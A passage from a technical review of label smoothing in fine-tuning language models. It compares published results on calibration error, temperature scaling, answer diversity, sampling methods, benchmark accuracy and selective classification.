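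An earlier paper, from a group that overlaps with Jin's team, reports different results. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tuned the same four models on a similar mixture of 3,000 questions at a learning rate 20 times lower. Their preferred method at this stage is in effect plain tuning on the answer letters, because they dropped its calibration term after finding that it made little difference.

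| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, smoothed | ECE, plain tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.190 | 0.024 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.122 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.101 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.187 | 0.065 |

Here plain tuning corrected most of the overconfidence, and smoothing did worse than plain tuning on every model. Training at a low learning rate on questions that the model often gets wrong can evidently lower its confidence without smoothing. At Jin and colleagues' higher learning rate, nearly plain tuning produced an ECE above 0.2 on all four models. Whether tuning leaves any overconfidence for smoothing to correct may therefore depend as much on the learning rate as on the data.

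Smoothing also did worse than plain tuning on ARC-Challenge, which Xiao and colleagues left out of the tuning data. Plain tuning raised accuracy on all four models. The smoothed models were between 4 and 9 points behind, and three of them scored below the original models. This is the most unfavourable controlled result for smoothing on multiple-choice questions, but it carries less weight because the paper does not give the smoothing rate. A rate of 0.1 should hardly have slowed the improvement from plain tuning.

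Both papers describe Vicuna as trained on human preferences, but according to Xiao and colleagues' appendix, its developers tuned it on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is ordinary instruction tuning. Vicuna had the lowest initial ECE in both studies, so its classification matters a little for judging how smoothing affects preference-aligned models.

### Temperature scaling on unfamiliar questions

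Temperature scaling has an advantage when the questions used to fit the temperature resemble the test questions. Jin and colleagues also fitted temperatures on Alpaca and applied them to the same multiple-choice exam.

| Model | Temperature from matched questions | ECE | Temperature from Alpaca | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.53 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.42 | 0.029 | 0.85 | 0.095 |
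| OLMo-2-7B | 1.98 | 0.059 | 1.48 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.44 | 0.056 | 2.00 | 0.274 |

The Alpaca temperature is below 1 for the Llama and Vicuna models, so it made these overconfident models more confident and worsened their calibration. For Mistral-7B, it adjusted confidence in the right direction but by much too little. Only OLMo-2-7B was about equally well calibrated with either temperature.

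Temperature scaling failed even more clearly in the CogCalib experiments. After Llama3-8B was tuned on HotpotQA, applying a temperature fitted to its free-text answers raised ECE on OpenBookQA's multiple-choice questions from 0.127 to 0.407.

The English study's figures for Gemma2-2B suggested that smoothing might do better than temperature scaling across different kinds of question, but Xiao and colleagues' ARC-Challenge test offers only mild support. Temperature scaling, fitted on the other exams, beat smoothing on three of the four models, though smoothing was clearly better on OLMo-2-7B (0.050 against 0.116). However, the exams are quite similar to one another. Jin and colleagues' Alpaca temperatures would have allowed a harder comparison, but the team had no valid smoothing run on that dataset.

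### The loss on general benchmarks

Jin and colleagues also checked whether their tuned models kept their general abilities, using HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, Winogrande and PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). After smoothing on the matched exam questions, average accuracy fell by 13.6 to 15.5 points in each of the four models, from 69.5% to 55.3% overall. Guessing would score about 35%, so the models lost roughly two fifths of their margin over chance. The nearly plain tuning on the same questions raised the average by about a point, so the questions didn't cause the drop.

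The paper's main text rules out smoothing on Alpaca because the data lack the labelled options the method requires, but the benchmark table includes a row for smoothing on Alpaca, with an average loss of about 4 points. It is unclear which run produced that row. It may come from a variant described in the appendix, which appears to turn Alpaca into multiple-choice questions with trivial wrong options and the correct answer always at A. The paper calls this variant invalid because accuracy collapsed.

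That row therefore provides no evidence about smoothing ordinary Alpaca answers. Label smoothing does not require answer options, and Huang and colleagues applied it to every answer token in the same dataset. A recipe needs questions whose answers can be marked right or wrong only if it sets the smoothing rate from the accuracy of each bin.

The text also attributes the severe degradation to the Alpaca setting, while the table shows the larger loss in the matched one. The wording may be loose, or the two rows may have been swapped, in which case the invalid run lost the 14 points and the matched run lost only about 4. If the table is right, the difference makes sense given the recipe, because trivially easy questions have a low error rate and so receive very little smoothing.

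### The collapse on free-text answers

The worst result came from free-text questions. Jin and colleagues trained each model on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, often about obscure people and things, and tested it on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions. They measured calibration with the method from *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). Like Nakkiran and colleagues' method, it groups sampled answers by meaning and estimates confidence from the size of the chosen group. Jin and colleagues drew 20 samples for each of 300 questions.

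| Model | Original | Calibration-aware tuning | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.051 | 0.112 | 0.917 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.153 | 1.000 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.072 | 0.180 | 0.305 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.074 | 0.087 | 0.363 |

This method measures confidence as agreement between samples, so a model can be completely confident and wrong every time. Vicuna's error of 1.000 means that, for essentially every question, all 20 of its answers fell into one group and that group was wrong. The Llama model's error of 0.917 implies an average agreement of at least about 92% and an accuracy of at most about 8%. Both errors are too large to come from models becoming somewhat overconfident about trivia.

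The errors of 0.305 and 0.363 are harder to interpret. They could come from a partial breakdown or from readable but badly overconfident answers. In the 2026 framework paper, five commercial models had errors between 0.26 and 0.48 on PopQA without breaking down. But OLMo-2-7B and Mistral-7B started at about 0.07 on TriviaQA, so smoothing clearly harmed them as well.

Calibration-aware tuning, shown in the middle column of the table, used the same data, learning rate and number of epochs, and its extra calibration term had only a thousandth of the weight of the ordinary loss. None of those models collapsed, so something specific to the smoothed target must have caused the collapse, most likely its strength. The five commercial models answered between 39% and 51% of PopQA questions correctly, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters would probably do no better. If Jin and colleagues set the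 smoothing rate from the error rate here too, it averaged more than 0.5.

Free-text answers have no fixed options, so label smoothing has to spread probability over the whole vocabulary. At a rate of 0.5, a model that fitted its target would pick a practically random token half of the time. An answer of three tokens and an end marker would be free of random tokens in about 6% of samples. At a rate of 0.1 the figure would be 66%, so sampling without any safeguard would still spoil about a third of such answers.

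Random tokens alone would produce 20 different nonsense answers, though, and the measured error could arise only if the answers agreed. Perhaps the models settled on one degenerate output, such as an empty answer or a repeated token, or the step that groups answers by meaning put all unreadable text into a single group. Jin and colleagues print no examples and no accuracy for the smoothed models, so we can't tell from the scores whether the answers lost diversity or were too scrambled to count as different.

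## Entropy and the diversity of sampled text

Label smoothing raises the entropy of a model's predictions, which could make its answers more varied, but no published study of instruction tuning seems to have measured this directly. The nearest evidence, from translation models and other training losses that raise entropy, suggests that much of the extra entropy comes from giving probability to tokens that make no sense, and that any gain in useful variety would depend on how developers sample from the model.

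### Three quantities called diversity

Answer entropy is the spread of probability over a few answer options, such as A to D, after discarding all other tokens. Token entropy is the spread of the next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary, usually averaged over the positions in an answer. Sample diversity is how much whole answers to the same prompt differ.

A model can have high token entropy and low diversity across its answers, or the reverse. Suppose a model opens its replies with "Sure" or "Certainly", each half of the time, and then always continues with the same text. The first token has one bit of entropy (0.69 nats), but the answers are the same in substance. A model that has memorised ten stories and picks one with its first word gives ten different answers, yet its token entropy, averaged over 300-token stories, is below 0.01 nats.

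Researchers use several measures of sample diversity. Distinct-n is the share of n-word sequences that are unique. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording between answers to the same prompt, so a lower score means more variety. Other measures compare embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. The NoveltyBench test uses a trained classifier to count the answers that differ in substance.

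Many papers also use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that for a problem with a chance p of success per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which doesn't depend on how the attempts differ. They trained a small model on school maths with reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning it on its own shortest correct solutions. Reinforcement learning lowered token entropy by 0.055 and fine-tuning raised it by 0.028, but pass@8 was almost the same (0.914 and 0.910). Among correct solutions alone, distinct-3 was 0.436 after reinforcement learning and 0.512 after fine-tuning, a difference in diversity that pass@8 did not reflect.

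### Measurements with smoothing

The main studies of instruction tuning with label smoothing report only one of these quantities, answer entropy. In the multilingual study, smoothing restored roughly half of the entropy that tuning had removed. Even if smoothing makes a model's internal features more diverse, as Huang and colleagues expect, its answers will not necessarily be varied.

In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) tested label smoothing at five rates from 0.03 to 0.20 while training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to write calls to software tools. Ordinary tuning reached 60.8% accuracy. Label smoothing raised this by at most about three points, and at some rates lowered it. They generated each answer by always taking the most probable token, so their results don't show how smoothing affects the diversity of sampled text. Jin and colleagues sampled repeatedly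 in their free-text test, but reported calibration error rather than diversity.

Earlier work on smaller language models gives mixed evidence on whether label smoothing makes text more diverse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Diversifying Dialog Generation via Adaptive Label Smoothing*, write that overconfidence makes dialogue models repetitive, and that ordinary smoothing can reduce this overconfidence but doesn't adapt to the context. *Label Smoothing Improves Neural Source Code Summarization* (2023) reports that, at a smoothing rate of 0.1, models that describe code used common words more often and fewer different words overall. That result concerns variety across different inputs, so it doesn't settle how smoothing would affect the variety of repeated answers to one prompt.

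### Random tokens in long answers

More entropy need not mean more useful variety. A model that fitted the smoothed target exactly at β = 0.1 would draw a token at random from the whole vocabulary about one time in ten. A 100-token answer would contain ten such tokens on average, and the probability of it containing none would be 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. These random tokens would make sampled answers differ a great deal, which would raise their scores on diversity measures such as distinct-n.

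Even a much smaller share of random tokens does damage. If the chance of a random token at each step is 0.7%, about half of all 100-token answers will contain at least one. For 500-token answers, a chance of 0.14% is enough to have the same effect.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *DC-MBR*, made the same calculation for translation and found that, at β = 0.1, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly gives a 30-token reference translation a probability of only 4%. They then measured the loss of translation quality in English-to-German models trained from scratch. In one test they sampled ten translations of each sentence and kept the one most similar to the others. The table gives BLEURT, a learned score of translation quality. Beam search, in the second column, looks for the most probable translation without random sampling.

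| Smoothing rate | Beam search | Chosen from 10 samples | Chosen from 10 samples, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 64.2 | 41.0 | 67.9 |
| 0.2 | 64.9 | 24.0 | 68.3 |
| 0.3 | 64.6 | 17.1 | 68.3 |

Label smoothing hardly affected the most probable translation but badly degraded the sampled ones. Most accuracy tests use only the top answer, so they would not detect this.

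An instruction-tuned model probably stays much further from the target, because one pass through Alpaca takes about 400 steps at a batch size of 128, whereas Yan and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps from random weights. The pretrained model begins with very little probability on absurd tokens, and smoothing pushes each one up very slightly, but the pushes add up to almost 0.1 over the vocabulary. If the model can raise all the irrelevant logits together by changing its internal vector in one direction, the tail could grow faster than the individual pushes suggest.

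Zhu and colleagues give a loose indication of how far tuning falls short of a soft target. They trained a model to match the predictions of a copy that was given the recorded answer. At uncertain positions, the copy initially assigned the recorded token a probability of 0.55, but the trained model assigned it 0.86, compared with 0.94 after ordinary tuning. They attribute the shortfall to the copy, which moved towards the trained model during training. Label smoothing uses a fixed target, so the gap could be smaller there.

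This would be easy to check by measuring how much probability a smoothed model from either of Huang's studies assigns, on ordinary answers, to tokens outside its top 50.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

Most chat systems don't sample from the full distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A temperature below 1 keeps every token but makes improbable ones even less likely.

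The next table shows how these methods would affect a model that fitted the smoothed target exactly, with β = 0.1 and Llama 3's 128,256-token vocabulary.

| Sampling method | Chance of a random token per step | 100-token answers with no random token |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 10% | 0.003% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0 | 100% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.004% | 99.6% |
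| Temperature 0.7 | 0.03% | 97% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.00001% | above 99.99% |

Top-p sampling removes the whole tail only if p is no higher than the recorded token's probability. At p = 0.95, the recorded token has a probability of only 0.9, so the method adds about 64,000 random tokens to reach 0.95. The other methods in the table work well because each random token is very improbable on its own.

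Yan and colleagues prove that a lower temperature can exactly undo smoothing in a perfectly fitted model. Their printed formula for the temperature omits the vocabulary size, so it gives a much lower temperature than a large vocabulary requires. To turn a fit at β = 0.1 into one at β = 0.001 with Llama 3's vocabulary, the printed formula gives a temperature of 0.32, while the corrected one gives 0.75.

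*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) provides some evidence that truncation has this effect in practice. The experiment trained a small translation model with and without smoothing, generated many candidates from each version, and picked the best with an automatic quality score. Without smoothing, results improved when the candidates came from plain sampling but got worse with top-p sampling at p = 0.6.

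Truncation also removes the extra entropy that was supposed to make answers more varied. In a perfectly fitted model, cutting off the tail and rescaling restores the unsmoothed probabilities, just as rescaling over answer options does. Any remaining useful variety must therefore come from imperfect fitting. If it comes from smaller logits overall, sampling an ordinary model at a higher temperature would have much the same effect, so a fair test would need to compare smoothing with that.

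A sampling cutoff can also exclude valid tokens. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 language models and found valid and invalid tokens mixed together far down the ranking. Its main procedure forced a model to continue with a particular token and complete the text, then had another model judge the result. A strict cutoff lost many valid continuations and a loose one admitted invalid ones, and this trade-off got worse over successive tokens. Larger models did only slightly better. Label smoothing can't fix the ranking, because its target gives valid and invalid alternatives the same probability.

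### GEM and the entropy bonus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, designed a loss called GEM to keep answers varied without making very unlikely tokens more probable. Ordinary cross-entropy lowers the logit of every token except the recorded one, in proportion to that token's probability. GEM instead uses sharpened probabilities, which Li and colleagues compute by dividing the logits by 0.7. If the recorded token has probability 0.9 and its main rival has nearly all of the rest, GEM lowers the rival's logit with a strength of 0.04 instead of 0.1. In the same example, it lowers the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million about 330 times more weakly than cross-entropy does. GEM therefore suppresses alternatives more slowly, but it never assigns absurd tokens a target probability.

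They tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts and model answers, and sampled 32 answers to each of 100 questions. Higher scores mean more variety on all three measures below.

| Model | Distinct word sequences | 100 − Self-BLEU | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five solved examples | 23.3 | 73.6 | 14.2 |
| Tuned with cross-entropy | 22.5 | 71.1 | 13.9 |
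| Tuned with GEM | 25.8 | 75.4 | 15.4 |

Ordinary tuning reduced variety only slightly in this test, and GEM more than reversed the reduction. The gains were clearer on the HumanEval coding test, where GEM raised pass@100 from 75.5% to 82.5% while the success rate of a single attempt stayed almost the same (32.7% and 32.6%). The GEM model's successes were therefore spread over more problems. In chat, where a reward model picked the best of 32 answers, GEM raised the win rate against GPT-4's answers from 47.3% to 50.4%.

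GEM also raised average token entropy from 0.42 to 0.76, but that increase alone is poor evidence of useful variety. If these entropies are in nats, mixing 2.1% of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary into the ordinary model's predictions would produce the same increase, and about 88% of 100-token answers would then contain at least one random token.

Li and colleagues found a similar effect when they added an entropy bonus to the cross-entropy loss. The bonus raised the probabilities of tail tokens, and a sampled answer contained fragments of other languages and a stray ".python". They show only one such answer, printed under a question it doesn't match, and a plot of next-token probabilities for another prompt. These examples illustrate the effect more than they measure it, though the mathematics supports it.

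How far does it carry over to label smoothing? Both methods favour a more even distribution, but their optima differ. With a bonus of weight γ and a single recorded token whose probability is p_y, the optimal logit gap between that token and every other is

gap = 1/(γ × p_y)

Li and colleagues used γ = 0.1. For Llama 3's vocabulary, this gives the recorded token a probability of about 0.77 and leaves 23% for the tail, more than twice the share under smoothing at β = 0.1. At γ = 0.01, the tail almost disappears. But the bonus raises very improbable tokens only weakly, because its effect on a logit shrinks with the token's probability. For a token with a probability of one in a billion, smoothing pushes several hundred times harder. The experiment therefore shows that training for entropy can make an instruction-tuned model produce nonsense, but we can't infer from it how much nonsense smoothing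 would produce.

In the GEM results labeled "GEM-LS", "LS" most likely stands for log-sigmoid rather than label smoothing. Li and colleagues don't define the abbreviation, but they say in their appendix that the experiments apply a log-sigmoid function inside the GEM loss.

### A wider comparison of training losses

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) reports the broadest comparison of this kind, with nine models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its main tests cover cross-entropy, GEM, focal loss, λ-PR and the paper's own method, TOFU, but not label smoothing.

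Focal loss gives less weight to tokens that the model already predicts well, so training concentrates on the rarer patterns in the data. TOFU combines this weighting with GEM. λ-PR ignores tokens whose probability is above a threshold, which also stops the model from becoming too certain. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that, up to a constant factor, GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed on logits divided by a temperature. GEM therefore trains the model to be right after its predictions are sharpened, so the unsharpened predictions remain softer.

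They tuned six of the models on Alpaca and sampled answers to two sets of open-ended prompts. The table shows averages over the six models. A lower Self-BLEU score means the answers are more varied. Another language model scored the quality of the answers from 0 to 5.

| Loss | Self-BLEU, stories | Quality, stories | Self-BLEU, short prompts | Quality, short prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 13.9 | 3.4 | 16.1 | 3.6 |
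| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Training with cross-entropy made answers much more alike in this test than in Li and colleagues' test. On stories, GEM and TOFU restored most or all of the lost variety while slightly lowering quality. TOFU again did best on NoveltyBench, which measures differences in substance.

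λ-PR is the most useful row for thinking about label smoothing. By Self-BLEU alone it would be the clear winner, but its answers were worse than those of the untuned models. A smoothed model that scattered random tokens through its text could get a similar pair of scores. Self-BLEU for smoothed models would therefore mean little without a quality score beside it.

On maths problems, variety can help even when single answers don't improve. For Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on the Minerva problems, TOFU raised coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, from 30.9% to 38.6%, while average success slipped from 15.1% to 14.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same model's coverage rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but its average success fell from 60.1% to 46.8%, a large loss for anyone who needs one good answer.

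### Encouraging entropy where there is a choice

Label smoothing moves the same share of the target probability to other tokens at every position, even though many positions have only one correct token. In "5 × 3 = 15", any alternative to "15" is a mistake, while the next sentence could begin in several ways.

*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the model's top two or three tokens and encourages variety only where the total is low, which is about 30% of positions in its best setting. At those positions it adds a penalty of (p − 0.5)², where p is the probability of the recorded token. At p = 0.95, the penalty cuts the upward push on that token's logit from 0.05 to about 0.007, and it never reverses the growth of confidence. It also weakens the downward push on every other token in proportion to that token's probability, so it helps a plausible synonym far more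 than an absurd word, unlike label smoothing.

They tuned two models on 20,000 maths examples and then applied reinforcement learning, which depends on varied attempts. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Self-BLEU on competition problems was 43.1 after tuning with cross-entropy, 38.5 with GEM and 35.6 with SED-SFT. The next table gives average accuracy over eight maths tests after reinforcement learning.

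| Loss used in tuning | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| GEM | 32.7 | 55.5 |
| SED-SFT at every position | 35.1 | 56.6 |
| SED-SFT at uncertain positions | 37.7 | 57.2 |

Restricting the penalty helped both models, which supports the idea that entropy should be encouraged only where more than one token is a reasonable choice. The size of the gain is much less certain, because applying the penalty to about 50% or 20% of positions, instead of 30%, gave the Llama model 35.7, no better than cross-entropy.

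Restricting label smoothing to uncertain positions would keep random tokens out of "5 × 3 = 15", but at those positions the smoothed target would still give "banana" as much probability as "Lyon". The target has to depend on the context to favour plausible alternatives.

Zhu and colleagues' method has this property. The copy that is given the recorded answer puts its remaining probability on alternatives such as "mass" for "weight" or "influenced" for "impacted". In 41 uncertain cases where the recorded token was "Next", its leading alternative was one of seven different tokens, depending on the context. After training, the model kept 10% of its probability on the original model's five leading tokens at uncertain positions, compared with 5% after ordinary tuning. Accuracy on the tool-use task reached 66.3%, higher than with any smoothing rate they tried. They again took only one answer per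 prompt, so it is unclear whether the preserved alternatives lead to more varied answers.

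## Instruction following, reasoning and the ranking of answers

Most published accuracy figures for smoothed models come from multiple-choice tests, which check whether the right option gets the highest score. The model never has to write an answer, keep to a word limit or work through a calculation in several steps. The most useful test of those abilities, from November 2026, found no clear effect at a smoothing rate of 0.1 and possible losses at higher rates, but it used one small model and one training run per rate.

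Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a model ranks its right answers above its wrong ones in confidence. In image classifiers, smoothing makes this ranking worse even when it improves accuracy. The main studies of smoothed language models don't measure this ranking.

### Instruction following, maths and code

Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient LLMs*, used label smoothing as a baseline for their own tuning method. They tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-1.7B-Base for ten epochs on 21,503 examples of general instruction data. Repeating the data that often tends to cause overfitting, so smoothing should have had a good chance to help.

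The tests required written answers. IFEval consists of requests with checkable conditions, such as a minimum length, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. GSM8K and MATH contain school and competition maths problems, and BBH is a set of 27 hard reasoning tasks. HumanEval+ consists of programming problems, scored here by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works.

| Smoothing rate | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | BBH | HumanEval+ |
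|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 37.9 | 53.5 | 33.8 | 54.2 | 78.4 |
| 0 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 24.3 | 45.2 | 68.0 |
| 0.05 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 19.4 | 47.5 | 68.8 |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 25.3 | 44.7 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 55.1 | 62.9 | 25.4 | 47.0 | 64.3 |
| 0.4 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 23.5 | 46.9 | 56.8 |

At β = 0.1, the first four scores differ from those of ordinary tuning by about a point or less, too little to separate from chance. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so a single score has a standard error of about two points. Training runs also seem to vary a good deal. The MATH score fell by five points at β = 0.05 and recovered at β = 0.1, and it makes little sense for weaker smoothing to do more harm. MATH has 5,000 problems, so the choice of questions can't explain a gap that large.

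Scores on IFEval and HumanEval+ both tend to fall as the smoothing rate rises. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems and a standard error of nearly four points, so the four-point drop at β = 0.1 could easily be noise, but the 11-point drop at β = 0.4 is less likely to be. The drop probably doesn't come from sampling random tokens. Daras and colleagues sampled the programs at a temperature of 0.8 with top-p sampling at 0.95. At that temperature, a model that exactly fitted the β = 0.4 target would give the recorded token a probability of about 97% wherever the training data had a single continuation, and top-p sampling would then remove every other token. Without a score for single attempts, we can't tell whether individual programs got worse or the ten attempts at each problem became more alike.

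Daras and colleagues also average the relative changes over eight tests, including three of factual knowledge. By this measure, smoothing did slightly worse than ordinary tuning at every rate, from −0.3% at β = 0.2 to −3.5% at β = 0.4. The −2.3% at β = 0.1 comes almost entirely from PopQA, where the score fell from 12.2 to 10.0, a relative loss of 18%. Without PopQA, the average change at β = 0.1 is about zero.

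Smoothing clearly failed to protect abilities that the model already had. Ordinary tuning cut the MATH score from 33.8 to 24.3, and no smoothing rate recovered more than about a point. The team's own method penalises the tuned model for departing from the pretrained model's predictions, after dividing both sets of logits by 2.5. It scored 40.4 on MATH and 83.7 on HumanEval+, but only 52.3 on IFEval. The difference between the two methods on MATH isn't surprising, because smoothing's uniform target contains no information about the pretrained model's predictions.

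None of the eight tests uses a judge to compare whole answers, as the chat benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench do. The tests also don't cover very long reasoning, because even the longest maths answers were limited to 1,024 tokens. In a separate experiment, the team tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to reason at length before answering, but left smoothing out of that comparison. They also didn't measure calibration, so it isn't known whether smoothing made the 1.7B model less overconfident.

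The tool-use experiment by Zhu and colleagues also required exact written output, with the right function call and the right arguments. Smoothing gained at most three points there. Ordinary tuning on this task lowered the model's IFEval score from 53.3 to 40.3. They checked general abilities only for the other training methods, so it is unknown whether smoothing would have reduced that drop.

### Small errors in long solutions

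An effect too small to notice on a multiple-choice test could matter in a long solution. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99, and one wrong step spoils the result, it gets 82% of 20-step solutions right. If smoothing lowered that probability to 0.98, the model would get only 67% right. This calculation is hypothetical and doesn't use measured effects of smoothing. It is also probably too pessimistic, because models sometimes correct their own mistakes.

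Results for focal loss, a different loss from label smoothing, give some reason for concern. In *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned six pretrained models on 20,000 worked maths problems and averaged accuracy over eight sampled solutions per problem. Focal loss, one of their baselines, gave far lower accuracy than ordinary tuning.

| Model | Before tuning | Ordinary tuning | Focal loss |
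|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.6 | 15.5 | 3.3 |

Label smoothing, like focal loss, puts little pressure on tokens that the model already predicts well and most of it on the hard ones. If the recorded token has a probability of 0.95, ordinary training pushes its logit up with a strength of 0.05, while smoothing at β = 0.1 pushes it down with a strength of 0.05. If the probability is 0.2, smoothing reduces the upward push only from 0.8 to 0.7. Jia and colleagues also tested a variant of their method that reduced the weight of only the easy tokens, and it also performed worse than ordinary tuning.

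The resemblance is limited, since smoothing didn't cause a collapse on GSM8K or MATH in the Qwen3 experiment. But the maths tests in that experiment always used the most probable token, whereas Jia and colleagues sampled. Any extra probability on wrong tokens makes sampling more likely to pick them, as the translation experiments showed. The smoothed GSM8K runs are worth repeating with sampled answers.

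### Answering only when confidence is high

One use of a confidence score is to decide whether a system should answer a question. In selective classification, the system answers if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the question to a person. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower the risk.

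A confidence threshold works only if right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The exact confidence values don't matter, because the operator can set the threshold on a validation set. Calibration depends on those values, so it can improve while the ranking of answers gets worse, or the reverse. Here is a made-up example with four answers, two of them correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence, ordinary model | Confidence, smoothed model |
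|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| B | Yes | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| C | No | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| D | No | 0.93 | 0.46 |

With five bins of equal width, the ordinary model's answers all fall in the top bin. Their average confidence is 0.96 and half are correct, so the ECE is 0.46. The smoothed model's answers all fall in the middle bin, with an average confidence of 0.52 and an ECE of 0.02, so by this measure it is far better calibrated.

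If each model answers only the two questions on which it is most confident, the ordinary model answers A and B and gets both right. The smoothed model answers C and A and gets one wrong.

A common measure of the ordering is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for the ordinary model and 0.5, the level of chance, for the smoothed model.

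### Selective classification in image models

Xia and colleagues trained image models that differed only in their smoothing rate, and found that smoothing consistently made selective classification worse. Their main tasks were classifying ImageNet images and labelling every pixel in street scenes. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the models classified every image, but with a 1% limit on error, the smoothed models could classify almost none. In one street scene, the ordinary and smoothed models both mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed model was much more confident in the mistake, relative to its other predictions, than the ordinary model was.

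The clearest figures come from a harder test that mixes ImageNet photographs with sketches of the same objects. Each model answered only for the 9,088 images it was most confident about, a tenth of the total. The table shows each model's error rate on those images.

| Smoothing rate | ResNet-50 | ViT-S-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 0.3 | 10.0% | 6.0% |

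At the usual smoothing rate of 0.1, errors among the most confident answers more than doubled in both ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-S-16, a transformer, so the effect isn't specific to one design. Much of the increase came from the sketches, which the models had not trained on. For ResNet-50, the error rate on accepted sketches rose from 6.4% to 17.8%.

Xia and colleagues explain this by subtracting the gradient of the ordinary loss from that of the smoothed loss. For the top-ranked option, the difference is

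extra downward push = β × (1 − P_error) − β/V

where P_error is the true probability that the top-ranked option is wrong, and V is the number of options. Take two images on which a model has the same confidence, although its answer has a 90% chance of being right on one and 30% on the other. At β = 0.1 and with 1,000 options, smoothing pushes the top logit down with a strength of about 0.09 on the first image and 0.03 on the second.The imbalance does no harm if the model fits the data perfectly. The smoothed target rises with the true probability, so a perfect fit would keep the right order. The damage comes from uneven fitting, where a model has learned some kinds of input well and is overconfident on others. The measurements agree with this account. Among predictions with similar confidence, wrong ones had higher top logits than right ones in the smoothed ResNet-50, while in the ordinary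 model the two groups were roughly equal.

The proposed remedy uses that difference and needs no retraining. Logit normalisation replaces confidence with another score, which the operator computes in three steps:

1. Subtract the average logit from every logit.
2. Raise the absolute value of each result to a power p, add them up and take the p-th root.
3. Divide the largest result from the first step by this total.

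Two images can both get a confidence of 0.88 when their leading logits are 15 and 13 for one and 20 and 18 for the other, with all 998 remaining logits at zero. With p = 5, their scores are 0.924 and 0.911, so the image with larger logits ranks lower. In a smoothed model, the answer for that image is more likely to be wrong. Xia and colleagues chose p on validation images and found that the method brought the smoothed models close to the ordinary ones, which gained very little from it. The score isn't a probability, so a system that also reports calibrated confidence would need a separate number for it.

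### Ranking in smoothed language models

It's unclear how much of this carries over to instruction tuning. The mathematics applies to any softmax classifier, and exam questions that differ from the tuning data are similar to the sketches in the ImageNet experiment. But the ImageNet models were trained from scratch for 120 or 300 passes through the data, far more than instruction tuning normally takes.

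The only text experiment by Xia and colleagues used small LSTMs, an older kind of network, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The network trained with label smoothing made fewer errors overall but more errors among its most confident answers. The smoothing rate was 0.6, much higher than usual, which with two classes gives the recorded label a target of 0.7.

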